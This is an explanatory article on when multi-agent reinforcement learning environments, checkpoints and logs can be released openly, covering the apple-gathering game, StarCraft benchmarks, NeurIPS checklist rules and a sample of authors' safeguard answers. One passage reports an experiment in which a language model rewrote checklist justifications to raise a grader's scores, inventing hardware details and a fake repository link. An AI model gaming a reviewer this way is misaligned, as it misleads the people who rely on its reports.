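# Release safeguards for simulation-based research: when a multi-agent reinforcement learning environment can be published openly and when access should be restricted

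## What a simulation study releases and what a safeguard is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error, guided by rewards, in a shared environment. The environment is nearly always simulated, because learning can take millions of steps and most early attempts fail. Researchers use MARL to study how cooperation and conflict arise, and to train agents that play games or control robots, vehicles or computer networks.

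Authors usually release files with a published study. These may include the simulator's code, the trained agents or recordings of human players, and anyone who downloads them can use them in ways the authors never had in mind. A safeguard is any measure that authors take at release to make deliberate harm less likely. It can be a licence, a filter, the deletion of names from a dataset, an identity check before download, or a decision to publish nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, including monitoring long after release. Authors who fill in the checklist of a large machine learning conference such as NeurIPS need the narrower sense.

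### Two agents and some apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a very simple game called Gathering. Two players move around a grid collecting apples. Each apple earns a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed number of time steps. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

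One time step runs like this:

1. The environment, the program that simulates the world, holds the full state $s$: where the players stand and which apples are ripe. From it the program computes an observation for each player, a coloured picture of the squares up to 15 ahead and 10 to either side.
2. Each player's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, picks one of eight actions: four directions of movement, two rotations, the beam, or standing still.
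3. The environment applies both actions together, works out the next state $s'$ and returns a reward $r_i$ to each player $i$.
4. A learning rule uses the reward to adjust the policy, and the loop starts again. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

The quantity each agent learns to increase is the expected sum of its future rewards, with later ones discounted: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}$, where $\gamma$ is 0.99. An apple 100 steps away therefore counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. To pursue that sum, each agent keeps an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of what it will collect if it takes action $a$ now and the best-rated actions afterwards. Experience corrects the estimate:

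$$Q_i^{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i^{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\Bigl(r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i^{\text{old}}(s',b)\Bigr)$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action $b$ in the new position. The target's weight is $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1. If the estimate for "step forward" was zero and the step lands on an apple, the estimate rises. The agent has only its own partial view of $s$. A small neural network stores the estimates and trains on random samples from roughly the most recent 100,000 steps. The share of actions chosen at random falls from 100% at the start of training to about 10% by the end.

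This is multi-agent because each learner treats its rival as part of an environment that keeps changing as the rival learns. Neither models the other as a learner. Leibo and colleagues found that after 40 million steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. The source code contains a beam but no instruction to use it, so inspecting an environment's code is a poor way to learn what agents trained in it will do.

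Researchers still use the game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) includes a version on a 38 by 16 grid with about 120 places for apples. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five players share an orchard, and a language model can play as one of them if the prompt includes the rules.

### What ends up in the repository

The most common release is the environment itself. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) came with public code for two apple games, including the settings and the probabilities that apples reappear. A recipient can use such an environment to train new agents, compare algorithms, or change the rules. They can also rewrite the reward to favor hits with the game's beam. In an apple game, this produces an agent that is good at firing a beam across a grid, which is of no use to anyone with bad intentions. Rewriting the reward deserves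 more thought if the actions are flight controls or network commands.

Training code contains the learning rule and its settings. The update rule above doesn't refer to apples, and it will run on any environment that supplies observations and rewards and accepts a short list of actions. Training code is therefore the most general thing a study releases, but often also the least novel, because standard algorithms are already in textbooks and public libraries. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, groups training code with configuration settings and technical papers as components for replication, and rates them a high risk for misuse because other people can adapt them. Solaiman was writing about large generative models, whose training recipes are valuable and partly secret, so the warning applies only weakly to another implementation of a textbook algorithm.

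A checkpoint is the saved weights of a trained network, which let the recipient use the network without training it. For Gathering, a checkpoint would hold roughly 34,000 numbers, assuming fully connected layers, and would run on any laptop. It would accept pictures in only one format and output only eight grid moves. The recipient could train it further, but couldn't give it instructions for a different task, as one can with a language model.

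Logs record what happened at each step. Other researchers can use them to check a claim, or to train a policy by imitation without running the environment. If people took part, the logs may also contain their messages and decisions, and releasing these could harm the participants regardless of how capable the agents are. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) names leakage, theft and harm to the people in the data as the risks of sensitive training data, and points to existing schemes for controlled research access.

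Finally, some tools connect agents to real systems. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) links a fast simulator to the Robotarium, a test bed of real robots open to outside researchers. Its evaluation covered four MARL algorithms, eight coordination tasks and more than 200 runs on the hardware. Unlike a pure simulation, a tool of this kind lets a policy's output control physical movement. This one works with only one model of robot on one test bed and does not simulate cameras or laser scanners, so it would be of little use to a malicious user, but a similar tool for commercial drones might be much more useful to one.

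These artefacts can also substitute for one another. If only the checkpoint is withheld, anyone with the environment and the training code needs only computing time to produce one. The rules of Gathering fit into one paragraph of a paper, and a programmer could rebuild the game from that paragraph, so withholding the code would keep very little from them.

### Misuse, accident and bad science

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts harms partly by who, if anyone, intends them. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A mistake is harm from a system that did not "know" its outputs would cause it, as in the paper's example of an agent running a power grid that overloads a line in need of maintenance. The distinction matters because the two call for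 different safeguards. Developers address misuse by trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors, and address mistakes mainly through ordinary testing.

Their definition of misuse is a little narrow for simulation research, because a recipient may never instruct the released agent and may instead use the environment to train a different one. Misuse here has to mean deliberate harmful use of any artefact by someone who obtains it.

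A released policy that steers a group of small robots can cause harm through misuse or by accident. Someone who deliberately sends the robots into a crowd is misusing it. If a laboratory's robots collide because its floor is more slippery than the simulated one, that is an accident, but a foreseeable one. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can score well by exploiting errors in the simulator and then endanger people near the real machine. An identity check at download would not prevent such an accident, but a clear account of what the simulator leaves out might.

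Intent separates misuse from accident, even when the technical event is the same. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) classifies retraining a language model to remove its refusals as misuse, but classifies it as an accident when retraining on harmless data erodes the refusals unnoticed.

Poor scientific use is a separate problem. Someone could easily overstate the Gathering result as a law that scarcity causes conflict and cite it in an argument about water rights. But Leibo and colleagues also built a hunting game, Wolfpack, and report a factor that encourages cooperation in one of the two games and discourages it in the other. Citing only the game that suits an argument is bad science, and restricting access would make the problem worse because critics need the code to show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of game.

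### From withholding to open download

Drawing on generative models announced between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman arranged the release options along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other programs send queries), downloadable, and fully open. Authors can also add gating, the selection of who gets in, to hosted, API or downloadable access. The table arranges the options as an author would meet them.

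| Option | What the authors can enforce | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full withholding | Nobody outside uses the files, barring theft or a rebuild | Yes, they can open up later |
| Hosted or API access | User accounts, rate limits, filters, monitoring, bans | Yes, by shutting the service down |
| Gated weights | Who receives a copy from them | Only for future downloads |
| Restrictive licence | Legal action against a violator they can identify | Not for copies already out |
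| Open download | Almost nothing | No |

The file leaves the authors' machine between the second row and the third. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at public weights, after which a developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch usage or switch the system off. Gated weights stay short of that boundary only while every recipient keeps the file private. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable systems for this reason, though still a barrier worth having. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's LLaMA 1 language model, released in March 2023, as proof that restrictions on who may hold the weights are hard to enforce. Hosting can also fail, as it did when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days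 after its hosted release began.

A licence deters people who worry about being sued. The Responsible AI License, for example, attaches conditions of use to a model, but the owner has to discover a breach and pay to pursue it, and nobody can watch what happens on a private computer. Companies and universities will mostly comply, but they are not the main concern. Removal from a hosting site is slightly more effective. Bengio and colleagues judge it a significant barrier to casual bad actors, though a motivated one can look for a copy elsewhere.

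Later versions of the gradient make useful changes. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, which separate an API that only answers queries from one that also allows retraining, and divide open releases by whether data and code accompany the weights and whether the licence restricts use. They no longer count staged release as a level, which seems right because staging is a schedule for moving along the other levels. OpenAI, for example, released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. More recently, Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, report that the company first had vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider and API access, and released the weights last. A developer can halt such a sequence at any point before the final stage.

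Kapoor and colleagues describe release by who may have each asset, for what purpose, and how that changes over time. This suits simulation studies better than a single scale from closed to open, because one study can open its environment, restrict access to its human data, and keep a checkpoint private. An author can also let outsiders use an environment without releasing its source code, by hosting it on a server that takes in their actions and returns observations and rewards.

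Solaiman and colleagues add that a file can be available without being usable. Running the open-weight language model Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which together cost about $200,000 in early 2025. That cost keeps some bad actors from using the model, whether or not the developer intended it to. A policy the size of the Gathering network can run without such expensive hardware, so cost would not keep them from using it.

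### Marginal risk and sim-to-real transfer

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues defined it for open models as the increase in risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already pose, and found too little research to settle most of the cases they surveyed. Releasing one more apple game when several are already public adds almost no marginal risk. But, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot, so "something similar is already out there" is a safer argument for a single release than for a whole field.

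Sim-to-real transfer is the degree to which a policy trained in simulation works on real machines, networks or people. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists four elements that can differ from their real counterparts, all of them present in the apple loop: the observation, the action, the next state and the reward. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran one multi-vehicle driving policy in a simulator, in a detailed virtual copy of their laboratory and on the physical vehicles. Performance fell, partly because the control software differed and partly because the surroundings grew more realistic. Aljalbout and colleagues recount that policies trained in simulation have also beaten human champions at drone racing, so such losses do not guarantee safety. Sim-to-real transfer is not a concern for Gathering, because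 no real machine takes its eight actions as commands.

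## The NeurIPS safeguards question and the rules of other conferences

Anyone who submits a paper to NeurIPS must fill in a checklist of 16 questions. In question 11, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", and gives pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. Authors answer Yes, No or N/A and justify their answer in one or two sentences, and MARL authors mostly choose N/A.

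### What question 11 leaves open

According to the guidelines printed under the question, N/A means that the paper poses no such risks. Models with a high risk of misuse or dual use (usefulness for both harmless and harmful ends) should come with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters. Authors who scraped a dataset from the internet should explain how they avoided releasing unsafe images. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and that many papers need none, but asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

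The checklist does not define "high risk". Authors must decide whether it refers to the likelihood of misuse or to the damage misuse could do, and whether only marginal risk counts. Two careful authors releasing the same network simulator could both follow the instructions and give opposite answers, one because attack software is already easy to find, the other because an automated attacker could do serious damage.

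The phrase "data or models" causes a different problem, because an environment is code. Question 12, on licences, covers "code, data, models", so the drafters did have a wider phrase available. One could argue that a simulator is a model of the world, but the examples suggest that the drafters had trained networks in mind. Probably nobody meant to exempt environments. For a study like Gathering, the apple game described earlier, the rules divide up the release like this:

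| Artefact | Does question 11 cover it? | Other NeurIPS rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not by name | Question 10 on societal impact, question 13 on documentation |
| Training code | Not by name | The same two, though question 10 excuses generic algorithms |
| Checkpoint | Yes, as a model | Code of Ethics on controlled use |
| Logs | Yes, as data | Code of Ethics on privacy, questions 14 and 15 if people took part |

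An author can therefore truthfully answer N/A without having thought about the environment. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), a paper from outside MARL, justifies N/A on the grounds that it releases only an attribution method and analysis code, and no pretrained models, generative systems or scraped datasets with a high risk of misuse. The answer looks right for that paper, but the justification covers only the checklist's examples and doesn't consider what a user could do with the code. Someone releasing a simulator of attacks on power grids could truthfully write nearly the same justification.

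N/A is also ambiguous. In the general instructions it can mean "not applicable" or "not available", but under question 11 it means that the paper poses no such risks. Readers can tell only from the justification whether an author considered the risk or skipped the question. A useful justification for Gathering would name the environment and give a reason, for instance that its eight actions control nothing outside a grid.

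### The "direct path" test in question 10

Question 10 asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. It concerns the work as a whole, so it covers environments. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational, with no particular application, but wants authors to point out any "direct path" to a negative application. For example, researchers who improve the quality of generative models can reasonably mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. Researchers who develop a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks don't need to mention that it might help someone train a deepfake generator faster.

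The difference seems to be how much someone else still has to do. A person with a better image generator only has to use it, while a person with a better optimizer must first decide to build a generator, collect data and train it. By this test, the learning rule in Gathering resembles the optimizer, and the apple game has no harmful application. An environment whose actions are flight controls or network commands is a harder case. The recipient still has to train a policy, but the environment's author has already chosen the task and written the reward, so the release is closer to the image generator than to the optimizer. The test measures only the length of the path to harm, though, and a possible catastrophe may deserve more attention than a nuisance even if the path to it is longer.

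NeurIPS asks authors to consider harm from technology that works as intended, from technology that gives wrong results in its intended use, and from misuse, "intentional or unintentional". Question 10 therefore covers accidents, while question 11 is limited to misuse. The suggested mitigations include gated release and ways to monitor misuse.

The two answers aren't linked, so an author can describe a harmful application under question 10 and then write N/A under question 11 without being asked to explain. An author who has identified a direct path to a harmful application should take that as a reason to look at the environment again.

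### Weapons, controlled use and outside scrutiny

Question 9 asks whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which NeurIPS (2026) sets out in its main-track handbook. Parts of the Code are much broader than question 11. Under the Code, authors should consider foreseeable situations in which their "technology", a term that plainly includes simulators, could injure or kill people through direct application, side effects or misuse. If an application could create security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents in the real world, they should take concrete steps to recommend or implement protection.

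The rule on weapons is stricter and narrower. NeurIPS does not accept research whose "primary goal" is to make weapons systems more lethal. Because the rule depends on purpose, it would exclude a paper written to raise a missile's kill rate but might well allow a paper on teamwork that uses an air-combat simulator, even if the two were released with identical code. The rule covers which papers the conference accepts, so it is little help to an author deciding which files to publish.

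The Code has two clauses on release that are in tension. Under the first, models with a high risk of misuse or dual use should have safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before they get access. This clause, too, refers to "models". Under the second, authors who release artefacts should also provide what outsiders need to understand and audit them, including code, weights and training settings. An author could arguably satisfy both clauses by giving auditors access to files that the public can't download, since the Code doesn't require scrutiny to be open to everyone.

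### Who reads the answers, and what can follow

Reviewers, ethics reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs all see the checklist, and NeurIPS publishes the final version of the checklist with the paper. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist before review, and asks reviewers to treat the answers as one factor in their evaluation. An answer of No or N/A is generally not a reason for rejection.

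A reviewer or area chair who suspects a breach of the Code can flag the paper for ethics review. The review form has boxes for major concerns, such as safety and security, privacy, and human rights (including surveillance). NeurIPS wants ethics reviewers to handle uncertain cases, and tells reviewers to take clear ones straight to the area chair. Its two examples of clear cases are a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The area chair may send the second paper back for revision or reject it. So an author whose simulator has an obvious military or criminal use could have the paper sent back or rejected for not discussing that use, even though the checklist would have accepted N/A.

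Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it, and the authors can see and answer their comments. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality. For violations of the Code, NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication status, remove people from the reviewing system, inform their home institutions, pass their names to sister conferences or impose sanctions at future meetings. It can open an investigation at any time, including after publication.

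Conferences can often use these powers only after an environment has been released. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints before and during review, and many researchers put their code online at the same time. Other people may have had the environment for weeks by the time a reviewer reads the answer to question 11, and no conference can recall their copies.

### How the wording developed

NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements and ethics review in 2020. A year later its program chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. Authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The chairs wanted authors to consider and at least document the limitations and possible harms of their work, with as little burden as possible. Authors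 could mark questions that didn't apply as N/A "without much additional work", and could leave the checklist out of the final paper.

The 2022 checklist had no question about safeguards. NeurIPS (2022) asked about negative societal impacts, and its guidance already included the direct-path test, the deepfake example and gated release as a possible mitigation. NeurIPS also warned that foundational research can still have societal impacts, and told authors to point out a direct path even if it was not specific to their work. The 2026 version contains neither remark. This matters for simulation research because it is easy for researchers to call their work foundational and not consider its impacts any further.

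Question 11 was in place by 2024, in almost the same words as today. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024), the organizers had carried the 2024 questions over from previous years, so Question 11 probably dates from 2023. Justifications for checklist answers were optional in 2022 but are now required for every answer, including N/A.

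### Other conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning has no equivalent of question 11. ICML (2026) requires an impact statement at the end of each paper, but offers a stock text for work with the usual consequences of advancing the field. Authors may copy it word for word, including the remark that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organizers warn that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review. As at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can only comment, and program chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases.

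ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines, adapted from the NeurIPS Code, set a standard similar to the direct-path test. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, application or data, and explain their decisions. They don't have to deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. ICML's written rules on weapons are more permissive than those of NeurIPS. ICML asks for a thoughtful discussion of the risks, while NeurIPS refuses some of the research outright. ICML (2026) also tells authors that easy availability of code will count in decisions on their papers, so withholding an environment may put an author at a disadvantage in review. An author who releases a risky environment needs only the stock text unless a reviewer objects.

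ACL Rolling Review, the shared submission system for the ACL conferences in computational linguistics, has a checklist that suits simulations better than the NeurIPS one. The *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* grew largely out of the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, but it defines artefacts as "code, data, models or other artifacts", so it clearly covers environments. Authors who create an artefact must address its intended use, and the guidance on risks suggests explaining how they can protect a system against misuse. Submissions that systematically give neither a relevant section nor a justification can be rejected without review. Few studies of apple-collecting agents would be submitted to a linguistics conference, but a study of a simulation populated by language models might be.

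Two other conferences that publish reinforcement learning research have relied on voluntary statements. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has asked authors to acknowledge a code of ethics and invited them to add an ethics statement. The Reinforcement Learning Conference included an optional broader impact section in its paper template in 2024, the year it first met.

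### Restricted access in the Evaluations and Datasets track

NeurIPS has a separate track for work on evaluation and data, and a new environment may fit better there than in the main track. The call for papers lists reinforcement learning environments as within scope (NeurIPS, 2026). The track's default is openness. If the main contribution is reusable software, such as an evaluation environment, authors must release the code at submission, and reviewers must be able to get it without a personal request. Everything must be public by the deadline for the final version.

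NeurIPS (2026) makes an exception for gated data in the track's FAQ if the restriction is necessary for the public good, as with ethically sensitive medical records. The access procedure must already exist, be open to a large section of the public, provide quick responses and be certain to last for many years. The model is PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, where anyone can qualify by learning and agreeing to the rules for handling data about people. A research group's offer to answer requests by email would almost certainly fail these conditions. Authors who gate data for other reasons risk rejection without review.

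Leaving out a gate can also cause problems. In its reviewer guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that doesn't seem to have appropriate gated access. A reviewer who doesn't know the field's best practice should send such a paper to ethics review. NeurIPS also accommodates legitimate gates by letting reviewers know who the authors are when the data are on an institution's gated platform for ethical reasons.

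These rules concern datasets, and they are inconsistent about whether an environment is one. For reviewing, NeurIPS classifies reinforcement learning environments as "Datasets and Data Resources". For hosting, NeurIPS (2026) treats an executable environment as code, which needs no dataset hosting. Dataset authors must supply metadata on the social impact of their data, including risks of misuse and any mitigations. This request is more specific than anything in question 11, but an author can avoid it by classifying an environment as code. However, an author who believes that access to an environment should be restricted has no written exception to rely on.

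Such an author would have more freedom in the main track. NeurIPS says that reviewers there cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. Authors must still give other researchers some way to reproduce or verify the results, but for closed-source models this can be access for registered users only. The Evaluations and Datasets track does allow one kind of withholding, a private test set, provided that the public part of the dataset is the main contribution. This is meant to keep test data out of the training of future models. The same arrangement could keep a few sensitive scenarios out of a public simulator, though the FAQ doesn't cover that use.

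### Do checklists work?

The best evidence comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2024, in which Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an assistant built on the language model GPT-4 before the submission deadline. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, the model received the paper with its appendices, the authors' answer and justification, and the official guidelines. It returned written feedback and a score, shown to authors as either "no concerns" or "needs improvement". Participation was voluntary, and only the authors saw the results. The assistant handled 234 submissions of 184 distinct papers because some authors resubmitted revised versions.

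Among the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the tool, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. Of 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. The complaints about strictness are plausible, since every submission received "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions and more than half received it on 12 or more.

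The results on safeguards are less informative than they look. Many authors answered N/A to question 11, and the assistant gave advice about responsible research, ethics or privacy on 199 of the 234 submissions. That figure probably reflects the assistant's tendency to give generic feedback more than risks the authors had overlooked, because Goldberg and colleagues found that generic feedback was the most common type on every question. On question 9, about the Code of Ethics, the assistant's scores varied as much between repeated runs on one paper as between different papers, so a single score was almost no use for judging a paper.

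The resubmissions are better evidence that feedback changes what authors write. The researchers could compare a first and a second version in 40 cases. Authors changed at least one justification in 39 of them and at least one answer in 22. More than half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on societal impact from N/A to Yes. A checklist should prompt this kind of reconsideration, but three is a small number and there was no comparison group.

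Longer justifications are not necessarily more truthful. Goldberg and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications to raise the assistant's scores while the papers stayed the same. After three rounds, scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the gains came from fabricated details, including a description of hardware absent from the paper and a placeholder link to a nonexistent code repository. A conference that used such a tool to enforce its checklist would reward authors for letting a language model write their answers.

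The experiment relied on volunteers, and the researchers received only 78 responses to the final survey. Nobody independently established which checklist answers were correct, so the error rates of both the authors and the assistant are unknown. The researchers also did not measure whether the checklist changed what authors released, which is the outcome that matters for safeguards. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, which is several generations old, but the assistant read only the text of the paper and ignored links to code. If a paper describes its environment as a coordination benchmark but its repository contains working network attacks, a tool or reviewer that reads only the paper will miss them.

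## StarCraft and grid-world benchmarks released without safeguards

MARL researchers usually test an algorithm on a benchmark that someone else has published, release their code and answer N/A to the safeguards question. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a good case for checking that answer, because its agents do nothing but fight. MARL researchers have also used it extensively to compare algorithms, according to *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a revised version.

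### Three marines against three marines

StarCraft II is a commercial strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the control of individual units in battle. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side and sees only what is near that unit, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The benchmark has 14 battles, one of them against 64 enemies, and the repository also contains some easier maps, such as 3m, where three marines fight three identical marines.

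According to *SVDE* (2023), a paper on a faster training method, an agent on 3m receives 30 numbers at each step. They mostly describe the distance, relative position and health of the teammates and enemies within its sight range. A dead teammate looks the same as one that is too far away to see. The agent picks one of nine actions: move north, south, east or west; attack enemy 1, 2 or 3; stop; or do nothing, which is the only option for a dead marine. An agent can see further than it can shoot, so it often has to move before it can fire.

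The whole team receives the same reward. In the default version it is

$$r_t = c\,(d_t + 10\,k_t + 200\,w_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the damage the team deals in that step, $k_t$ is the number of enemies it kills, and $w_t$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. The constant $c$ scales the total so that a team can earn at most about 20 in a battle. On 3m, killing all three enemies brings 230 points in bonuses before scaling. The formula has no penalty for losing a marine, although dead marines can't help to win. If neither side has won after 60 steps, the battle counts as a defeat.

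Samvelyan and colleagues used one small network for every marine on the team. It has an input layer, a recurrent layer that stores 64 values as a memory of earlier steps, and an output layer that scores each action. With 30 observed numbers and three more to identify the marine, the number of weights comes to

$$\underbrace{33\times 64+64}_{\text{input}}+\underbrace{3\,(2\times 64\times 64+2\times 64)}_{\text{recurrent}}+\underbrace{64\times 9+9}_{\text{output}} = 27{,}721$$

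The exact figure varies slightly with the implementation. At four bytes per weight, the checkpoint is about 110 kilobytes, smaller than a typical photograph. Training algorithms may also use a description of the whole battlefield (48 numbers on this map), but the trained agents act only on their own observations.

### What a thief could do with the checkpoint

A stolen 3m checkpoint that wins nearly every battle would not be much use even for cheating at StarCraft II. The policy can't gather resources or construct anything. It reads data directly from the game engine instead of the screen, and it controls modified marines. Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the units' automatic return of fire so that agents would have to learn when to shoot.

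The policy wouldn't work on most other SMAC maps either. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) explains that policies can't transfer between maps in the original benchmark, because the size and meaning of the observations and actions depend on the troops involved. With five marines against six, for example, an agent receives 55 numbers and has 12 actions. A stolen checkpoint from the ordinary 3m map has no input for a fourth marine. The researchers got around this limitation by padding every map's observations and actions with zeros to match the largest battle, 27 marines against 30.

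Using the policy outside the game would be even harder. To steer armed robots with it, the thief would need sensors that report the position and remaining "health" of everyone nearby in the game's format, a control system that turns "move north" into motor commands, and a weapon that can carry out "attack enemy 2". Anyone with all this would already have built almost the entire weapon system. The checkpoint would add a rule for choosing targets, learned in a game where wounded marines shoot as well as healthy ones.

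Samvelyan and colleagues have already published the tactics in plain English. They include concentrating fire on one enemy at a time, not wasting shots on an enemy who is about to die, and retreating from slower or shorter-range attackers while shooting at them. Training is also quick. In *SVDE*, six algorithms all reached a median win rate of at least 90% on 3m after about half a million steps, and a training run on the benchmark took between one and five hours, so stealing a trained policy would save only a few hours of computing.

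SMAC's environment code connects learning agents to StarCraft II, which the recipient must install separately. PyMARL, the training framework released alongside SMAC, is more general. It contains five MARL algorithms, and its modular design makes it easy to extend. PyMARL is the part of the release most likely to help someone with a different, harmful project, but descriptions of its algorithms were already public.

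### Particles and grid worlds

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) looks more harmless because its agents are just dots moving in a plane. In its Spread task, three agents must each reach a different landmark without colliding. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents (*MASTARS*, 2026). A real robot with a good positioning system could supply all of these values.

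So a policy trained on Spread is in one respect closer to physical use than a policy trained to kill marines in StarCraft. The risk is still low because the skill is trivial. Three robots that can spread out to three marked points are no more dangerous than robots running ordinary navigation software. A benchmark's theme is therefore a poor guide to how its policies would behave outside it.

Melting Pot, a suite that DeepMind released in 2021, consists of grid worlds closer to Gathering, in which agents harvest, trade, cooperate or compete. It tests how trained agents behave with unfamiliar partners, so the release has to include checkpoints of other trained agents to play those partners. Like the Gathering network, these checkpoints take in small pictures of a grid and return moves, so it is hard to think of a harmful use for them.

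### Twenty-nine answers to the safeguards question

N/A is therefore the right answer for benchmarks like these, but the reasons authors give for it are less reliable. The 29 answers discussed here come from 2025 and 2026 preprints that include a completed NeurIPS checklist, though NeurIPS may not have accepted all of these papers. The preprints came from a few earlier leads and ten full-text searches of arXiv for the checklist's heading. About two thirds are on multi-agent learning, and the rest are hand-picked papers on related subjects, such as single-agent reinforcement learning and simulated economies.

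Most searches included the wording of a likely reason, so the mix of reasons partly reflects the search terms. The counts apply only to this sample and can't show how common a reason is in the field. Each answer appears once, under its main reason.

| Main reason | Answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing risky is released | 13 | Whether the authors considered the environment |
| The work is confined to simulation | 6 | Whether the policies could run elsewhere |
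| The work is theoretical | 4 | What the accompanying code can do |
| No reason, only a statement that there is no risk | 4 | Everything |
| Misuse would take extra effort | 1 | How much effort |
| The research is about trustworthiness | 1 | Who else could use the method |
| The benchmark is already public | 0 | Whether the study adds anything risky to it |

Twenty-eight of the answers are N/A. The exception, a Yes, comes from a paper on simulated humanoid robots.

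### Lists of what is not released

The most common justification in the sample is a list of things the authors aren't releasing, often taken from the examples in the question. *MAGIC* (2026) says it releases no dataset, foundation model (a large general-purpose model) or deployed system. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a way of training agents and says it releases no new pretrained models, high-risk systems or scraped datasets. Both answers may well be correct, but neither mentions an environment.

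Some answers do little more than restate the question. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that it releases no models or datasets with a high risk of misuse. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives nearly the same justification but refers to "dual-use concerns" instead of high risk. *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (2025) states that the authors *used* no high-risk data or model, although the question is about what they release. *Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (2026) denies only that its risks are comparable to those of language models or image generators, but software can be much less dangerous than a language model and still need a safeguard.

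*DynamAuction* (2026) shows most clearly what such lists can miss. Its main contribution is an environment that simulates repeated auctions for training bidding agents. The authors answer N/A to question 11 because there is "no release of pre trained LLM or data". In the next answer, on licences, they say they created "this simulator", and they also confirm that their code is openly available. They know they are releasing an environment, but they leave it out of the one answer about misuse. Their answer on societal impact gives only a benefit, that the work will help people train better agents for such auctions.

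The simulator probably isn't very dangerous. Someone could use it to train bidders to collude to keep prices down, or to exploit competitors in a real auction, but this would work only if the simulated auction closely resembled the real one. A sentence on that point would have been a much better justification.

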